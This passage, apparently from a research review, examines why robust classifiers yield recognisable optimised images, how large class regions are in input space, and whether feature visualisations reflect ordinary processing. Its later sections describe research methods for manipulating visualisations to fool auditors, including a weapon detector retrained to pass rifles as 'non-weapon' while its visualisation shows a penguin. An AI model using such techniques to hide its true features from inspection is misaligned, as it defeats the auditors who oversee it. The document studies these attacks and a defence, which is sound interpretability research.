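*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. It assumes that natural images lie on a curved surface, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the cube. Any small change to a photograph can then be split into a part along the surface, which leads to other natural images, and a part that leaves it.

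To classify well, a network has to respond to some changes along the surface, because the correct label changes there. Responding to changes that leave the surface does not help it fit the training data. Robust training penalises both kinds of response, but only the penalty on responses along the surface conflicts with accuracy. The network therefore loses its sensitivity to changes that leave the surface first. Its gradient then lies mostly along the surface, so following it produces more natural pictures.

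For very small random changes, a network's relative insensitivity off the surface and the alignment of its gradient along the surface are provably the same quantity. Suppose the gradient has a component of length 3 along the surface and one of length 4 perpendicular to it. The squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, so changes that leave the surface cause 64% of the network's response to random noise. If robust training reduces the 4 to 1, their share falls to 10%.

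In the simple case of a linear scorer trained with a penalty on the size of its weights, the weights are a weighted sum of the training images, so they contain no component that the data lack. Gradient ascent from a black image therefore produces a blend of training images, some with negative weight, until a pixel reaches its limit.

Srinivas and colleagues refine the claim by separating the part of an image that carries information about the class from the part that doesn't. They prove that following the gradient of the best possible classifier changes only the informative part. For example, if cats and dogs appeared equally often on every background, ascent would change only the animal.

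In tests on CIFAR-10, networks were trained with several methods, including random noise and gradient penalties, at many strengths. As the strength increased, the networks became less sensitive to changes off the estimated surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed roughly constant. The similarity between their gradients and those of a diffusion model, which estimate the direction towards more probable images, rose, peaked at a moderate strength and then fell. At the highest strengths, though, the networks stopped responding even to changes along the surface, and their accuracy dropped steeply. More robustness therefore doesn't always give better exemplars, and adversarial training is only one of the ways to get them.

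Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training reduces off-surface sensitivity in deep networks. Their theorem also describes small changes to a natural image, whereas someone making a strong stimulus may start from noise and move a long way. The theorem doesn't explain why following the gradient from noise should lead towards the surface.

### Logits as energies

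Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, treat a classifier as a model of which images are probable, an idea that Srinivas and Fleuret later used to explain why logit ascent gives structured images. An energy-based model gives each input a number, its energy, with low energy meaning high probability. Grathwohl and colleagues set the energy of an image x together with a class c to −f_c(x), the negative of the logit. This gives

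p(x, c) = exp(f_c(x)) / Z and p(x) = Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) / Z

where Z is an unknown constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the first formula by the second gives back the ordinary softmax. A shift of all an image's logits, which the softmax ignores, does change how probable the image is under this model.

Any classifier can be read this way, including one whose exemplars look like static, so the reading alone can't explain why robust networks are different. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training resembles the training of JEM, a network that Grathwohl and colleagues designed to classify images and also to give real images low energy. JEM's training generates images by taking noisy gradient steps towards low energy, then adjusts the weights to raise the energy of those images. Adversarial training also uses gradients to find inputs that strongly affect the network,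 then adjusts the weights to reduce the effect.

JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.8% for a comparable ordinary network. Without any adversarial training, it was considerably more robust than a network trained only to classify, though often less robust than adversarially trained networks. Grathwohl and colleagues then started from noise and optimised images on three networks until the probability of "car" was above 90%. The result was unstructured noise for the ordinary network, "somewhat structured, but unrealistic images" for an adversarially trained one, and images with features of cars and natural pictures for JEM.

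The middle result suggests that some of the quality of Santurkar and colleagues' images came from their starting images, although stopping at 90% may also have ended the ascent too early. The energy reading can't fully explain the results, because all three runs raised a class probability, which doesn't depend on the part of the logits that all classes share. Energy training must therefore have improved the features that separate "car" from the other classes, as well as the model's estimate of which images are probable. In practice, JEM's training regularly broke down and had to start again with different settings.

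### Too many features in one layer

The most recent of these explanations, from Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), concerns how a network stores what it has learned. It assumes that each feature a network detects corresponds to a direction in the activity of a layer. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the layer represents more than n features, so their directions overlap slightly. Natural images activate few features at once, and the network can suppress the small interference between them.

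An attacker can combine small amounts of interference from many features. Suppose the direction for "beak" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 99 unrelated features. Activating each of these by 0.1 adds 99 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99, to the apparent strength of "beak", almost as much as a real beak would. An input that does this is a faint mixture of 99 unrelated features, which would look like noise. If adversarial training reduces the overlaps, gradient ascent can raise the score only by producing an image that contains a beak.

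Gorton and Lewis tested the first part of this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was present less often, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing, known as superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition predicted, so superposition doesn't fully explain how vulnerable a network is.

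In ResNet18, a full-size network, superposition could be measured only indirectly, by training sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a layer's activity as a sum of a few features. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders described more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. In the last block of layers, PGD attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

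Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other reason why the descriptions would improve, but Ilyas and colleagues' account may supply one. If adversarial training stops the network from using many faint patterns, the network has fewer features to represent, and its activity becomes easier to describe. Both accounts could be right, since losing non-robust features could cause the loss of superposition. The accounts still differ on whether the static contains patterns that predict the class or only exploits overlaps inside one network. The experiment with altered labels is evidence that the patterns are predictive, but Gorton and Lewis reply that the attacks encode combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. They did not test whether less superposition makes optimised images more recognisable, and they have no method for changing superposition in a full-size network.

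### Recognisable images without robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, produced recognisable images without adversarial training. Their classifier receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It combines predictions from several layers using a rule that limits any one layer's influence. Attacks on the classifier produced changes that people could interpret, and optimising images from scratch produced pictures of the target classes. They proposed that if attacks on a model typically look interpretable, the model will also be robust. Under a standard set of attacks, they reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

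Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the classifier's randomness and its combining rule had hidden useful gradients from the standard attacks. They trained the classifier with the published code, replaced the rule with a simple average while searching for attacks, and averaged the gradient over many random versions of the input. The resulting images also fooled the original classifier. With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, its accuracy was 11% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62% under the standard attacks, and 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 48%. The gradients were still clearly interpretable.

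Recognisable exemplars don't prove that a network is robust. Salvatore and colleagues found in 2026 that fairly robust networks can still yield noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's images may depend heavily on how their classifier prepares its input, which involves random shifts, noise and multiple resolutions. Researchers add the same devices to gradient ascent to make images from ordinary networks readable. In this classifier they are part of the network, but they may still act as an image prior.

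### Which network the image describes

A robust network's exemplar of a goldfish is an unreliable guide to the features an ordinary network uses to recognise a goldfish, because adversarial training changes which features a network uses, and usually lowers its accuracy. In Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, the ordinary classifier averages the weak features and ignores the strong one, while the robust classifier uses only the strong one, so their strong stimuli have nothing in common. Ordinary and robust versions of real networks probably overlap more.

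Ilyas and colleagues similarly conclude that image priors hide patterns that are meaningful to an ordinary network. They argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

A robust network's exemplar can still suggest features to test in the ordinary network. To test them, researchers can show the ordinary network the same image and edit out the features one at a time. Santurkar and colleagues' Inception Scores are a partial version of this test, because Inception was a separate network and gave their images confident labels. But its confidence may have come from faint patterns as well as visible features, and the score doesn't separate the two.

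One could also make the network only slightly robust. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against very small changes so that it keeps high accuracy. Such a network may be closer to the ordinary one, but similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar features, so its exemplars need the same test.

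## How much of the input space does a network assign to a class?

An ordinary network gives high confidence to many images that look like static, and Salvatore and colleagues (2026) measured how widely these images spread through the cube of possible pictures. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs to which a network assigns that class with confidence above a chosen threshold. For CIFAR-10 the threshold is a class probability of 0.9:

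PM(c) = { x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) ≥ 0.9 }

They argue that an ordinary network's perceptual manifold extends in nearly every direction of the cube, while photographs of the same class vary in only 10 or 20 directions. They propose that this causes adversarial examples, because a region that large would pass close to every image.

In geometry, a manifold is a smooth shape with a definite number of dimensions, like a curve or the surface of a ball. A perceptual manifold of CIFAR-10 pictures strictly has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space, even in a robust network. This is because if an image has a cat probability of 0.95, every image close enough to it also has a probability above 0.9, whichever pixels differ. Salvatore and colleagues used a looser measure of dimension, the number of directions in which samples from the region vary substantially.

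### Sampling the region

Each sample started as an image with every pixel value set at random between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then increased the logarithm of the class probability until the probability passed the threshold. The largest sets contain a million samples. Plain gradient ascent failed on some networks, mostly the more robust ones, so those runs used the Adam optimiser or added momentum or random noise.

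Because the ascent stops at the threshold, each sample lies just inside the region, on the side facing its starting point. Many of the samples are probably not strong stimuli, since an ordinary network gives plenty of photographs a probability above 0.9. For CLIP, the threshold was a similarity of 0.6, about twice what natural images reach, so those samples are strong stimuli.

### Two ways to count dimensions

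The participation ratio starts from the covariance matrix of the samples, which records how the pixel values vary together. The matrix's eigenvalues λ_i give the variance along each of D perpendicular directions, and the ratio is

PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is n. With eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0.5 it is 2.8, and with 10, 1 and 1 it is only 1.4, because one direction dominates. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer version of matrix rank, which counts every non-zero eigenvalue equally.

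The two-nearest-neighbour method (2NN) estimates the dimension d of a set of samples from the distances between them. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. The number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^d, so when d is large, a slightly bigger radius takes in another neighbour and the ratio is close to 1. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.035 for twenty. The method finds the d that best fits all the ratios.

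This works only if the samples are dense enough for neighbours to be close, and the number needed grows exponentially with d. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) warns that with small samples in high dimensions, the geometric assumptions behind such estimators fail at most of the points. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their 2NN values for networks as lower bounds. On CIFAR-10, these values were still rising roughly logarithmically with sample size at a million samples, whereas the participation ratios had levelled off.

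### The measured sizes

| Network and class | Dimensions of the cube | PR of the region | PR of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP at full size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

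The 2NN method gives slightly higher values for photographs, about 24 on CIFAR-10 and 45 for the scene pictures compared with full-size CLIP. For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.8 because robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% probability to the correct class, even for photographs they classify correctly.

CLIP assigned a string of random letters as large a region of the input space as "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both regions looked like noise. So the size measured for CLIP does not depend on whether the description means anything.

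Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) rose. But adversarially trained networks produced recognisable samples only for classes where the dimension was very low. A network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples were unrecognisable for every class. A network with 60% produced recognisable dogs and horses, with ratios of about 300. A network with 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80, but its samples for higher-dimensional classes still looked like noise.

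These samples started from uniform noise, without any image prior. That may be why so few are recognisable compared with the images that Santurkar and colleagues made from class-specific starting images.

### Distance to the region

Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to explain why a high-dimensional region should lie close to every image. The region is a filled ellipsoid with d axes, placed at random in a cube of D dimensions. Take a random image and look at its difference from the ellipsoid's centre. Each coordinate is the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, whose average square is 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the image has to cover the whole difference. In the other d directions it only has to reach the edge. The expected squared distance is therefore about

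(D − d)/6 + ( max{0, √(d/6) − R} )²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius, the root mean square of its semi-axes.

For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. With d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. With d = 3,060, it is 12/6, or 2. Two random noise images have an average squared distance of 512, so the 20-dimensional region is about as far from a random noise image as another such image is. A squared distance of 2 is equivalent to changing each pixel value by about 0.026.

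The second term complicates the argument, because it vanishes at d = 3,060 only if R is at least 22.6. The derivation doesn't restrict R, but the region has to fit inside the cube. The squared semi-axes of an ellipsoid inside the cube add up to at most D/4, which limits R to about 0.5. The second term is then about 488 and the total about 490, hardly less than for the 20-dimensional region. The total stays this high because most of a high-dimensional cube's volume is towards its corners. The largest ball that fits inside this cube has a radius of only 0.5, while the corners are 27.7 from the centre.

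High dimension alone therefore doesn't bring a region close to every image. The region must also extend into the corners, which a real region can do because it need not be an ellipsoid. The measured distances are better evidence than the model. The squared distance from random noise to the sample that ascent reached was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. These distances are upper bounds, since the region may contain a closer point. As a check, Salvatore and colleagues also measured the distance to the "truck" region from photographs of other classes. This distance was consistently slightly shorter than the distance from noise, and the two were closely correlated across networks.

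### How much of the size comes from the starting noise?

Samples that start as random noise and barely change during optimisation are still nearly random noise, which varies in every direction. The high dimension may therefore come from the starting images.

The participation ratio of the noise can be calculated without a network. For N images of independent noise in D dimensions, the ratio estimated from the samples is about DN/(D + N). This gives 3,063 for a million CIFAR-sized noise images, and Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 for an ordinary network. For a million full-size noise images it gives about 131,000, close to the figures for ResNet-50 and CLIP. The 2NN estimate for a million full-size noise images would be roughly 3,400, and the reported lower bound for CLIP is 3,450.

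Two results in the paper's appendix fit this reading. For ordinary networks, nearly all the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance lie in a narrow peak around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12 (about 0.083) in every direction. The samples also have equal power at all spatial frequencies, as white noise does.

The participation ratio is also unaffected by anything the samples have in common, because covariance measures variation around the average. If ascent added the same faint cat to every noise image, the ratio would stay at its maximum. If instead every run started from a plain colour and ascent added no randomness, the starting images would differ in only three numbers. The finished images would then form a set of at most three dimensions, even though the network and its region had not changed.

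So for ordinary networks and full-size CLIP, a near-maximal participation ratio shows little except that the samples stayed close to where they started. The ratio is not independent of the distance measurement, and the two correlate across networks partly because of the method, since a longer ascent replaces more of the starting noise. This conflicts with Salvatore and colleagues' interpretation of the dimension, but not with their distances. It is still remarkable that an ordinary network's "cat" region lies close to almost any noise image, and to photographs of other things.

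The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because the figures of 10 to 20 describe pictures that people took, while the perceptual manifold contains every picture the network would assign to the class. People would also assign far more than photographs to a class. For example, they still see a cat when a cat photograph 112 pixels wide is placed in the middle of a 224-pixel field of static. If the photographs alone have a participation ratio of 20 and typical contrast, adding the static raises the ratio to about 500. A fair human figure would therefore be well above 20, though probably still far below 130,000, because a slight change to pure static does not make a person confident that it shows a cat.

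Even the figure for photographs is somewhat uncertain. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a participation ratio of 260 for CIFAR-10 classes, not 10. It also reports that about 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, which would limit the ratio to at most about 121. The two reported numbers can't come from the same eigenvalues, so the lower figure is more credible.

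### Dimension and volume

An image can't have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the ten CIFAR-10 regions don't overlap. On average, each fills at most a tenth of the cube, and each of the 1,000 ImageNet regions fills at most a thousandth of its own. The fact that a region has 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions doesn't mean that it fills 99.6% of the cube.

The true share of a given class could be much smaller. Suppose a region has a flat edge and contains everything beyond it. If the region fills one millionth of the cube, the squared distance from a typical noise image to the edge is only about 1.9. A region can therefore be close to almost every image and still contain very few random images. At a squared distance of 100, the share is less than one part in 10^260. Robust training can shrink a region exponentially in this sense, and the distances support this without any estimate of dimension.

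One could measure the volume directly by feeding a network uniform noise and counting how often each class passes the threshold before any ascent. This would work only for classes that pass it reasonably often.

### Cutting the space at random

Fort and colleagues estimated the dimension of a class region by finding how large a random flat slice of the input space must be to meet it reliably. This method does not depend on how widely samples spread. In a room, a random line and a random plane normally meet, because their dimensions add up to three, but two random lines normally miss. Two random flat subspaces normally meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, and a theorem by Gordon extends this approximately to irregular sets. So if the input space has dimension D, and slices of dimension d* are just large enough to meet a class region reliably, the region's effective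 dimension is about D − d*.

For each slice, Fort and colleagues took a training photograph from outside the target class, chose d random directions and searched for an image of the target class by changing the photograph only along those directions. They recorded the highest target-class probability they reached, repeated this ten times for each d, and found the d at which it typically passed 50%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, fewer than 72 directions were enough for every class, so the regions have an effective dimension above 3,000. Other kinds of starting point gave the same result.

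Starting noise can't inflate this measure, so it supports the claim that the regions are large. However, the effective dimension depends on the share of directions from the starting photograph that lead to the region, which reflects both the region's size and its distance. The search, as Fort and colleagues describe it, also lets the image move any distance along the slice, so pixel values can leave the legal range. In unbounded space, almost half of all directions lead to a region with a flat edge, however far away it is, and even a single random line will meet it.

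They found the opposite trend to Salvatore and colleagues. Class regions had more dimensions in wider networks, networks trained on more images, and networks more robust to added noise and other common faults. They had fewer in networks trained on shuffled labels. The exception was averaging the predictions of several networks, which improved accuracy but reduced the dimension. Robustness means different things in the two papers, and random noise is much easier to resist than an attack. Among ordinary networks, better ones may have larger class regions, while adversarial training reduces them.

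### Confidence far from the data

Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, become extremely confident far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for inputs scaled up without limit, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many pieces and is linear on each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one piece, where every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical weights there, one logit almost always grows faster than the rest, and its class probability approaches 1. If the top two logits grow as 0.3α and 0.1α, the first class has 88% of the two classes' combined probability at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50.

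A photograph with one pure white pixel can't be multiplied by anything above 1 without leaving the cube of valid pixel values. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, although the same idea can in principle produce confident predictions. The theorem also guarantees high confidence only in some class, not in a chosen one, so it doesn't explain why ascent succeeds for every class from almost any noise image. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up is more relevant there, because it applies inside the cube.

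Hein and colleagues also found that training can remove much of a network's confidence on noise images. They made half of every training batch from noise images and penalised confident answers to them. Networks trained this way still gave confident answers to slightly altered noise, so they used gradient steps to find the most confident image that changed each pixel value by at most 0.3, and penalised that instead. This greatly reduced confidence on noise while keeping a similar error rate on normal pictures. In such a network, samples that start from noise would have to move further to reach a class region, and the measured dimension would probably fall, even if the network had learned nothing new about the class. A low dimension therefore does not guarantee better exemplars.

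### One region or many pieces?

A class region could be connected or split into separate pieces. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that each region in a ReLU classifier is a union of polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces, and such a union need not be connected.

*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) recounts a theorem by Nguyen and others that rules out islands in some networks. Every decision region is connected if no layer is wider than the one before it, all weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and able to output any real number. Typical image classifiers don't meet these conditions. ReLU never outputs a negative number, and the first layer of a ResNet-50 is wider than its input, producing about 800,000 numbers from 150,528.

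The evidence for these networks is experimental. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) introduced a method that searches for a path between two images with the same label. It starts with the straight line between them. If the line leaves the region with that label, the method moves the midpoint back into the region and repeats the process on each half. This method found paths between images of the same class in ImageNet networks.

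A connected region can still have a hole, like a ring. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested for holes by joining four images of one class into a loop and trying to stretch a surface across it without leaving the class. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers. On an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill loops around the hole, provided the hole was not too small. They checked the surfaces only at sampled points. The four corners of each loop were ordinary photographs, so the result doesn't show whether an optimised image made from noise belongs to the same connected piece as the photographs of its class.

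Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, explored regions of high confidence by moving perpendicular to the gradient. They started from a photograph of a goose and moved it towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the move that would change the "goose" confidence, and added a small correction to keep it high. The final image looked like the terrier, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still labelled it "goose" with high confidence. Over many such pairs, the final images differed from their target photographs by only about 0.008 per pixel value.

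The straight line from the original photograph to the final image also stayed in the region, with an average confidence of 0.96. Since this worked for arbitrary targets, Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the region as star-like, with arms reaching from a goose towards the target images. By contrast, confidence fell almost to zero partway along the straight line from a real goose to an ordinary adversarial example (another photograph altered to score as "goose").

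Adversarial training did not remove the arms. On a robust ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by about 0.029 per pixel value, with some pixels changed much more, and they occasionally showed traces of the original photograph. But the region between the arms was fuller. Average confidence in triangles formed by a photograph and two final images was 0.83 for the robust network and 0.56 for the ordinary one. So a robust network's region can look small from random noise and still be large around photographs. Adversarial training only controls predictions within a small distance of the training images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust networks still draw the boundaries between categories in different places from people.

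### A single draw

A strong stimulus is one sample from a vast region, so even a recognisable picture of a goldfish is weak evidence about what the rest of the goldfish region looks like. The strong stimuli of a class occupy a smaller region inside the one Salvatore and colleagues sampled, because they have to outscore the photographs. Nobody in this line of work has measured how much smaller it is for ordinary classifiers. The CLIP results suggest that the smaller region is still very large, since samples that met a threshold twice as high as natural images reach still looked like noise.

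Many samples together can reveal class features that a single sample doesn't show. One could run the ascent from thousands of noise images, subtract each starting image from its result, and average the differences. The random parts would mostly cancel, leaving any features that the network associates with the class in a fixed position. The participation ratio discards this average. Features that can appear anywhere in the picture would also cancel, so finding them would require comparing image statistics, such as colours or textures, instead of pixels. In the most robust networks a few samples may be enough, because samples with 80 to 140 effective dimensions have much more in common.

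## Does a strong stimulus show how the network handles ordinary inputs?

Most people who make a strong stimulus want to know how the network classifies photographs. The stimulus can help only if whatever drives the class score to its extreme also drives the score on photographs. Erhan and colleagues hoped in 2009 that the input a unit responds to most might be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Olah and colleagues went further in 2017, arguing that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany those causes in photographs.

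For a linear scorer the assumption is true, because each pixel value has the same weight in every image. A small departure from linearity can break it. Suppose a goldfish score is

score = fins + 10 × max(0, speckle − 2)

and no photograph has a speckle value above 2. On every photograph, the score is simply the amount of fins. But ascent from noise, which has plenty of speckle, gains ten times as much from adding speckle as from adding fins. The strong stimulus is then mostly speckle, and it reveals almost nothing about how the scorer treats photographs.

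### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that break the assumption on purpose. Their first device, a fooling circuit, makes a class output respond to feathers in photographs while its optimised image shows a donut. It has six units. D is the network's existing donut output and F its existing feather output. E is a small added classifier that looks at the input image and returns 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by gradient ascent. The other three units combine them:

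B = max(0, D − kE)  
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))  
A = B + C

where k is a large constant. Take k = 100. For a photograph of a feather with F = 12 and D = 1, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 12 and A is 12. For an image in the middle of gradient ascent with the same F and D, E is 0, so B is 1, C is 0 and A is 1. The gradient of A now runs only through the donut output, and the ascent draws a donut.

The circuit depends on E telling optimised images from photographs, which turned out to be easy. Ascent starts from noise and produces images that still don't look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on about 1.3 million photographs and 472,500 optimised images, including unfinished ones, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. It still recognised optimised images made without the usual random shifts, scalings and rotations, and it was 99.19% accurate on images made from an adversarially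 trained ResNet-50.

They gave every output of GoogLeNet (Inception-V1) a circuit of this kind, so that each class showed the image of another class. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made an output show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contained the picture. The original outputs D and F keep their own optimised images, so someone who inspected every unit could notice the trick.

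In a second method, which needs no classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added a second term to each unit in a layer of ResNet-50, with a negative offset large enough to keep the term at zero for every natural image they tried. Optimised images usually activate a unit much more than photographs do, which is the property that defines a strong stimulus. The method relies on this property to push the added term above zero, and the term then dominates the gradient ascent. All 512 units in the layer produced nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy did not change.

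The robust ResNet-50 was slightly harder to manipulate in this way, because some photographs activated its units more than the optimised images did. Geirhos and colleagues had to base the offset on the 99th percentile of activations for natural images, and accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

### Changing the weights instead of the wiring

Extra units are easy to spot for anyone who inspects the network's structure. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, leave the structure alone and retrain the weights. The attacker chooses a target image x_t and must know roughly where the ascent will start. Between the starting region and the target, the attacker trains the score to follow

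f(x) = C − (γ/2)‖x_t − x‖²

where C and γ are constants. The gradient of this function is γ(x_t − x), which points straight at the target from everywhere. Each ascent step of size η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηγ. If ηγ is 0.1, about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps.

The training loss has two parts. One penalises departures from the chosen gradient on images between the start and the target, and the other penalises changes in activity on training photographs. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the importance of the second part. Bareeva and colleagues tested the trade-off on the "wolf spider" output of a ResNet-50, with an image of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball as the target. They used CLIP to measure how similar the optimised image was to the target.

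| α | Accuracy of the network | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.5% | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 22.0% | 0.60 |

At α = 0.64, the attack lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and the output still separated pictures of wolf spiders from other pictures almost perfectly. The optimised image had a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the target photograph. On small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the optimised image reproduced the target almost exactly.

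Larger networks lost less accuracy when manipulated. Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 CIFAR-10 networks of different depths and widths, then altered each one so that its optimised image for "cat" showed a goldfish. The smallest network lost 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost between two and five. Natural photographs also worked better as target images than artificial pictures.

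As an example of what an attacker might hide, they trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP with all assault rifles relabelled as "non-weapon". An auditor who optimised an image for the relevant internal feature would normally see a rifle and could discover that rifles count against the label "weapon". After the attack, the image showed a gentoo penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as "non-weapon" and recognised 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before.

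As a defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the photographs that activate the feature most. The top 100 photographs before and after the attack had about 91 images in common for the rifle feature and 72 for the wolf spider output. These counts correspond to Jaccard similarities (shared images divided by all distinct images in the two lists) of 0.84 and 0.56. An auditor sees only the later list, but a list full of rifles beside an optimised image of a penguin is enough to raise suspicion. This defence needs a suitable collection of photographs, and an attacker could try to change the top photographs as well. Bareeva and colleagues note that others have already done this by retraining.

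### Do photographs and optimised images take the same path?

These attacks prove that a network's behaviour on photographs does not determine its strong stimulus, but they don't show how often a strong stimulus fails to reflect how an untampered network handles photographs. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues took an ordinary Inception-V1 and measured path similarity, which compares the activity that two images cause in each layer.

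For each layer, they ranked the activity values for each image by size and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if both images put the values in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the result:

normalised similarity = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s is the average correlation between photographs of a class and images optimised for that class. The other two terms are the average correlations between two photographs of the same class and between two photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means an optimised goldfish resembles a goldfish photograph as much as another goldfish photograph does, while a value of 0 means it resembles one no more than a photograph from a different class, such as pizza, does.

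The study used ten random classes and ten optimised images for each, made by Olah and colleagues' method. Comparing all the photographs with one another would have taken about 1,800 years, so the study used a sample. The normalised similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. It rose in the last third, though some rise is unavoidable because the images were optimised to maximise a unit in the last layer. Two other measures of correlation gave the same pattern.

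To test whether an unfamiliar style of picture could explain the low values, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the photograph comparisons on two other collections, one of which contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Photographs of the same kind of object in these collections still caused much more similar activity than the optimised images did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result.

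Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how networks process natural input, but the measurements support a narrower claim. The correlation compares each detector at each position in the image, which gives 802,816 values in the largest layer of Inception-V1. If the same fin detectors respond in the top left corner for one image and in the centre for another, their responses do not match. Optimised images often contain scattered fragments, so part of their low similarity may reflect layout. Later layers divide the image into fewer positions, which may also contribute to the rise in similarity there.

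The correlation also weights all activity equally, whether or not it affects the class score. Görgün and colleagues studied an ear detector in ResNet-50. One channel responded strongly to an animal's ears and another to the background, but only the ears affected the detector. An optimised image that shows the right kind of ears on a strange background would have low path similarity, even though it correctly shows what activates the detector.

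An image can also pass the path similarity test and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues point out that if a network recognised cows only by the grass under them, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass while wrongly suggesting that the network responds to the cow. They present path similarity as a necessary check but not a sufficient one. Given the ears example, it isn't necessary either if the aim is only to find the features that matter.

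### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, replied that a better method can produce optimised images with natural internal activity. They define a prototype of a class as an input that maximises the class's logit while the activity it causes stays close to that of natural images. Their method changes the pixels directly, without the frequency scaling that Olah and colleagues use:

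1. Start from random pixels and adjust them until all classes have roughly equal logits.
2. Before each step, move, scale and rotate the image at random.
3. Raise the logit of the chosen class, and penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels.
4. Repeat for 512 steps.

Natural activity influences the prototypes through the choice of random movements, although step 3 does not refer to it. Tagade and Rumbelow made goldfish prototypes for ResNet-18 with 125 combinations of movement, scaling and rotation, and kept the combination with the highest path similarity to goldfish photographs. That combination rotates the image by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its width.

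They then tested the method on 11 other classes. For each class, they averaged the activity caused by 100 photographs and calculated the rank correlation between that average and the activity caused by various images. The table gives the means over all layers.

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of the class | 0.54 | 0.56 |
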